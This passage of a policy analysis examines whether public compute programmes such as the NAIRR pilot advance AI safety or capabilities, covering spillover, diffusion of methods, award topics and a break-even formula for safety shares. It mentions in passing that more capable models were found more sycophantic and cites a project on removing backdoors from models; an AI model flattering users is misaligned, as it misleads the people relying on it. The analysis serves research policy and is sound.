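A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability is still useful for comparing two training methods on the same model, where differences in general ability matter less. Ren and colleagues accept this but say that researchers often ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. Their study is from 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, so the exact correlations may have changed. Still, its results suggest that work on some safety topics is less likely to advance capabilities. The more capable models in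 the study were more sycophantic, so general capability gains were not solving the problem. Using compute to reduce sycophancy, one of the faults that Chen and colleagues' agents worked on, is therefore unlikely to be capability research labelled as safety research.

Ren and colleagues also warn that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants. Applicants for public compute could do the same.

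### How new capabilities spread

Once researchers publish a better training method, anyone with suitable machines can use it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines what happens as better chips and algorithms that need fewer operations make training cheaper. Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

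Suppose a university group publishes a method that halves the compute needed for training. A startup can then spend $1 million on a model that would previously have cost $2 million. More developers can therefore reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A frontier lab with $1 billion can also train a model that would previously have cost $2 billion, which they call the performance effect. The lab stays ahead, so it will usually be the first to reach a new capability, including a dangerous one, and others will follow as costs keep falling.

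The performance effect makes dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, while the access effect leaves less time to prepare before many people have them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading companies could use that time to build defences, such as tools that find software flaws before attackers do. They are less hopeful about biology, where a stronger model might not find a cure for something a weaker model helped design.

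Frontier labs benefit more from this exchange than universities do, because they can read academic papers but keep many of their own methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. They add that improvements made inside the labs now spread mainly when employees change companies. Public programmes also train people who may later work at these labs, but it is unclear how many will work on capabilities, or how many would have learned the same skills elsewhere.

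Open models spread capabilities even faster, because users do not have to train them. A group using public compute could improve an existing open-weight model with a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO) and publish the result.

Published methods also spread easily between countries. Both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use the AdamW optimizer and byte-pair encoding, a way of dividing text into tokens that British academics developed for language models. Both also use a Chinese company's method for tracking word order. Restricting a public programme to domestic researchers would therefore do little to prevent developers abroad from using its published results.

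### Is public compute too small to matter?

Defenders of public compute can reply that this adds very little to what companies already do. Frontier labs have far more chips than the public programmes, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers with more compute can test more ideas for better algorithms. Labs would probably soon find, on their own, many of the methods that a university might discover.

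In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

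The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included models from other labs. Progress across the industry also seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* found strong evidence of this in three of four measures.

A university discovery helps a lab less if the lab is working twice as fast, because a method it would once have found six months later might now take it only three. This does not apply to smaller developers, who may have no other way to get the method. Labs also treat ideas themselves as valuable. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". University researchers normally publish this kind of information.

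The main evidence against the "too small" reply is that many important algorithms took little compute to develop. Barnett read the original paper behind each of the 36 innovations and, where the details allowed, added up the operations used in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. Nine needed hardly any operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, although testing some of them required hundreds of chips.

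Barnett's estimates for all 36 methods add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half of what CSET estimated the NAIRR pilot had allocated. The true gap may be smaller, because CSET's figure appears to assume chips running at full speed. Barnett's estimates also leave out failed experiments, earlier research and much of the testing needed to show that a method works in larger models, so researchers given the same amount of compute would not have produced all 36. The list also excludes methods that companies kept secret and post-training methods such as DPO. Even so, a programme with far too little compute to train a frontier model can still have enough to discover methods that frontier models use.

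More public compute might increase the academic share of such discoveries. Among the innovations in Barnett's data that took a measurable amount of compute, academics produced five of the nine that took less than 10²¹ operations, but only one of the 18 that took more. Lack of compute may have kept them out of the larger projects. Timing could also explain part of the difference, because many of the innovations that took less compute are older and industry has since come to dominate the field.

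Barnett found that the compute used to develop each new method grew about 2.5 times a year, excluding methods that needed almost no operations. If that continues, a typical new method in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations to develop, nearly a third of the NAIRR pilot's early allocation. Public programmes of the present size could then support very few such projects.

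## How the rules for handing out compute change the answer

Researchers can develop a safety method or a capability method with a modest amount of compute, so a programme's effect depends heavily on which projects it supports. Officials cannot control what researchers discover, but they write the calls for proposals, choose the review criteria and set conditions on publication.

### The case for targeting

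In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues treat compute allocation as a policy tool and give NAIRR as an example. They call broad efforts to get compute to nonprofit groups "laudable", but think targeted efforts may work better when a government wants a particular kind of technology. They reason that policymakers who can tell which projects reduce risk can give those projects compute first, an approach based on differential technological development. Choosing among projects matters more for compute than for data, because a government can share a dataset with everyone but can give an hour on a chip to only one group.

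Sastry and colleagues warn in a footnote that subsidised compute still needs oversight. They expect the great majority of academics and nonprofits to use it for socially useful work, but poorly supervised public funding has paid for unjustifiably risky research in other fields.

They also doubt that governments can do much more to speed up AI as a whole, because progress is already fast and private investment keeps growing. They wrote this in February 2024, and companies have spent far more since. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, according to company figures cited in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). If they are right, capability research on public machines changes the overall pace very little.

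The most ambitious option in the paper is a "CERN for AI Safety", named after the European particle physics laboratory. Several countries would share the cost of a large computing cluster to study how AI systems behave and how to control them. Reserving the whole cluster for safety would avoid much of the work of sorting projects, though some results would still advance capabilities. The countries would also have to agree on who runs it. Sastry and colleagues see no widespread agreement on how to govern any international AI project, and warn that in the worst case an oppressive government could end up controlling the technology.

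### What NAIRR asked for and what it supported

The NAIRR Pilot's first call, in early 2024, was nearly safety-only. It emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and listed five kinds of research, including testing AI systems, making models more interpretable and ensuring that they obey safety guarantees. Reviewers could also consider proposals in healthcare, the environment, education and other AI research, but only as a second priority.

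The pilot supported 35 projects in this round. NSF's director said reviewers had rated 50 positively but there were not enough resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. The table sorts the topics in the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) and in announcements from two participating institutions, Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* and a notice from New York University's Tandon engineering school.

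| Kind of work | Topics in the announcements |
|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability or evaluation | Language model safety and security; models that follow safety rules when handling images and text |
| Other trustworthy AI | Deepfake detection; privacy; synthetic data that protects privacy; security of medical images; trustworthy AI for science |
| AI as a tool for other fields | Permafrost mapping; crop pests; climate research; AI substitutes for large simulations |
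| Possibly capability research | A foundation model for aquatic sciences |

None of these topics is obviously aimed at making general-purpose models stronger, but the labels are debatable. The NYU project, for example, concerns uses such as self-driving cars, where a model that reliably follows safety rules is both safer and easier to sell. The announcements do not give the number of projects or GPU-hours for each topic, so the share of compute that went to safety cannot be calculated from them.

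Safety was less prominent in later calls. The call that opened in May 2024 had 13 focus areas, and only one was mainly about AI safety, reliability, security and privacy, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. Another was for creating open-source foundation models for specific applications. By September 2025 there were six areas, according to *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025). One of them combined interpretability, security and trust with AI methods for scientific discovery, so a project could fit that area without doing any safety research.

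NSF's public reporting does not show clearly what happened to the mix of projects. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, reported 350 approved projects from more than 600 requests and broke down the GPU-hours by scientific field, but a computer science project could be safety research, capability research or neither. Of the four projects Antypas highlighted, two were related to safety: a project on removing backdoors (behaviour an attacker has hidden in a model) and the Utah tests of compressed language models. The other two were about farming and wildfires.

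### How much NSF grant money went to trustworthy AI

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* gives a better estimate for NSF's ordinary research grants. Analysts searched the awards of NSF's computer science directorate from 2018 to 2022 and found about 1,000 possible AI grants a year. They drew 100 at random from each year, read the 500 titles and abstracts, removed the grants that were not about AI and sorted the rest by main purpose.

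An estimated 10 to 15% of AI funding went to trustworthy AI, with no clear trend from 2018 to 2022. Robustness, which means reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions or under attack, received about 6%. Interpretability and fairness received about 2% each, while privacy grew from under 1% to over 6% during the period. Including grants for which trustworthy AI was only a secondary aim raises the total to about 18%.

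The smaller percentages come from very few grants. If all grants were the same size, 2% of 500 would be ten grants in five years, and the true number is lower because many of the 500 had nothing to do with AI. The analysts acknowledge that the sorting also depended on their judgement.

The analysts counted university computing clusters as capability spending, because clusters are useful for AI research in general. A cluster that an interpretability group used every day would therefore have lowered the estimated share for trustworthy AI. They also measured grant money, which may be a poor guide to compute. A mathematician working on robustness may need no GPUs, while a project that trains a vision model may need thousands of GPU-hours.

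### An illustrative break-even calculation

A simple formula gives the minimum share of public compute that would have to go to safety research. The example values are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of any programme.

Let a be the share of public compute that goes to safety research and b the share that goes to capability research. The rest goes to other work, such as climate science. Let k be the spillover, so that k = 0.2 means ten hours of safety research advance capabilities as much as two hours of capability research. Let S and C be the compute that the world already uses for safety and capability research.

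If the programme provides P hours, safety research gains aP hours, a proportional increase of aP/S. Capability research gains bP hours directly and the equivalent of kaP through spillover, an increase of (b + ka)P/C. P cancels out, so safety gains proportionally more when:

a / (b + ka) > S / C

In Gan's starting scenario, a frontier lab uses 5% of its compute for safety research and 50% for capability research, so S/C is 0.1. With b = 0.3 and k = 0.2, the break-even safety share a is about 3.1%. At a share of 8%, the left-hand side is 0.25, which is above S/C, so safety gains more. At 2%, it is about 0.07, which is below S/C, so capability gains more.

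These two shares happen to match the Federation of American Scientists' estimates that robustness and interpretability together received about 8% of AI grant money, and interpretability alone about 2%. If public compute were distributed the same way, the result would depend on whether robustness counts as safety research.

| Change to the example | Break-even safety share |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
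| Safety research advances capabilities as much as capability research does (k = 1) | 3.3% |
| Capability research gets 60% of public compute (b = 0.6) | 6.1% |
| Safety already has 6% of all research compute (S/C = 0.064) | 1.9% |
| Safety already has three tenths as much compute as capability (S/C = 0.3) | 9.6% |

Spillover barely changes the result because safety projects use so little of the compute. The existing balance between safety and capability matters much more. The 6% in the table is Anthropic's estimate for its own research compute, as Gan reports it.

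The break-even share would rise if frontier labs did much more safety research themselves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a suggestion by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that labs reserve at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. If every lab did this, S/C would be at least 5, and with the other values in the example, no safety share would be high enough to break even.

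The formula assumes that an hour of compute is equally productive in both fields. Suppose instead that 1% more compute speeds up capability research by 0.5% but safety research by only 0.25%, because safety research depends more on people thinking. The break-even share then doubles to about 6.3%. University safety researchers could be more productive than average if they work on problems that companies neglect, and that would lower the break-even share.

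The formula also ignores what happens after publication. A single idea that frontier labs adopt could matter more than the division of GPU-hours.

People who think AI development is already dangerously fast may care more about how fast AI advances than about the ratio of safety to capability research. If safety research receives 8 of every 100 public GPU-hours, capability research receives the equivalent of about 32.

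### Fixed safety shares in Gan's model

Gan uses the 5% and 50% figures in a model of a single frontier lab. A regulator decides how the lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, with limits on how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the lab continues at full speed for 18 months. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8%, with all the extra compute taken from customers, lowers that chance to 57.7%. Giving safety research about 26% at first and 5% later lowers it to 52.1% with the same loss of service to customers, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger.

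Gan then considers a regulator who must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works, and tests 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety work does not advance capabilities, the chosen rule comes within 0.28 percentage points of the best fixed rule a fully informed regulator could pick from the same options. When safety work advances capabilities, the gap reaches 5.9 points in the main case. Knowing in advance whether this spillover occurs would remove that gap, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

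The gap arises because the fixed safety share is too small. With spillover, moving compute to safety causes less delay and less loss to customers, so an informed regulator would give safety research a larger share. The break-even formula leaves out this effect because it holds the shares fixed.

Gan's percentages do not apply to NAIRR, because a public programme has no paying customers to compensate and does not control how fast frontier AI advances. The model's catastrophe risks are also assumptions. Still, the model suggests that anyone setting a fixed safety share should try to measure spillover.

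The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that policymakers specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to safety, to society's defences or to putting existing AI to use. Overall progress could still be faster than it is today.

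Moving even a little of the companies' compute could do more than a public programme. Half a percent of the chips OpenAI expected to have by the end of 2025 would roughly match all the NAIRR pilot's machines, by CSET's early estimate. But a public programme can choose its own projects now, without new powers over companies.

### The available rules and their costs

NAIRR's rules are still open to change. Its new operations centre is working out how the permanent resource will operate, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

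A public compute program could reserve part of its compute for safety research. Reserving 10% would exceed every break-even share in the table above. But reviewers might fill the quota with weak projects, or applicants might relabel capability work to qualify. Chips could also sit idle if too few people applied, although demand for Britain's Alignment Project grants makes that seem unlikely.

A call for proposals limited to safety research is stricter and easier to explain, but it excludes useful work in medicine or agriculture. Supporters of a national research resource may not accept that permanently.

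Project review would let staff question risky proposals while keeping the programme open to everyone. At least two reviewers already read each full NAIRR proposal. According to Michael and Middelkoop, the reviewers consider its fit with the focus areas, its readiness and feasibility, the team's experience, the need for NAIRR's resources and the estimate of compute. None of these criteria covers whether the results could be dangerous or make AI more capable. Michael and Middelkoop present one request for 50,000 GPU-hours as an excellent example of estimating compute. Half of those hours are for a task called "Efficient transformers", which, judging by its title, is capability research on the type of neural network behind most language models.

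The Federation of American Scientists suggested that NSF could ask every applicant for AI funding to explain how the project contributes to trustworthy AI. NAIRR could add a similar question about capability effects. Applicants would only have to write one more paragraph, but the programme would have to find reviewers who could judge the answers, and a decision can already take three months. Reviewing only the largest requests more strictly, as Heim and Anderljung proposed, would save time but miss discoveries that need little compute, such as FlashAttention.

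Staged publication means releasing results in steps, for example by telling developers about a new attack before publishing the code. This would slow the spread of dangerous methods, but NAIRR currently requires all project results to be open. Secrecy would also make safety results harder for other researchers to check and use, and students need publications to find jobs. A delay that applied only to projects flagged by reviewers would do less harm. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers who use subsidised compute to release defensive technologies openly.

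A government could also give safety researchers cash instead of compute, as NSF has done with $10.9 million in grants for safe AI. Cash can pay for staff, which many AI researchers say they need more than chips. Sastry and colleagues also note that many economists prefer cash to payments in kind. But academics who rent GPUs have to compete with companies for them, and a government may find it harder to monitor a rented cluster than one it owns.

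Any rule that favours safety research requires someone to recognise which research counts as safety. Sastry and colleagues call allocation "a blunt tool" because it depends on knowing in advance which projects will help and which will do harm. Gan reports that even Anthropic, which can see everything its staff run, based its 6% estimate on their best-effort labels for a single week. A cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that does not reveal whether the customer is using a method such as DPO to make a model safer or to make a chatbot more popular.

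Projects are easier to judge after they finish. NAIRR projects last up to a year and end with a report, so the programme could ask safety researchers to include results on general capability tests and consider those results when the researchers reapply. NAIRR also publishes each project's title, abstract and allocated resources. Analysts could use these to sort past allocations as the Federation sorted grants, but weight each project by its GPU-hours. If two people sorted the list independently, their disagreements would show how reliable the labels are.
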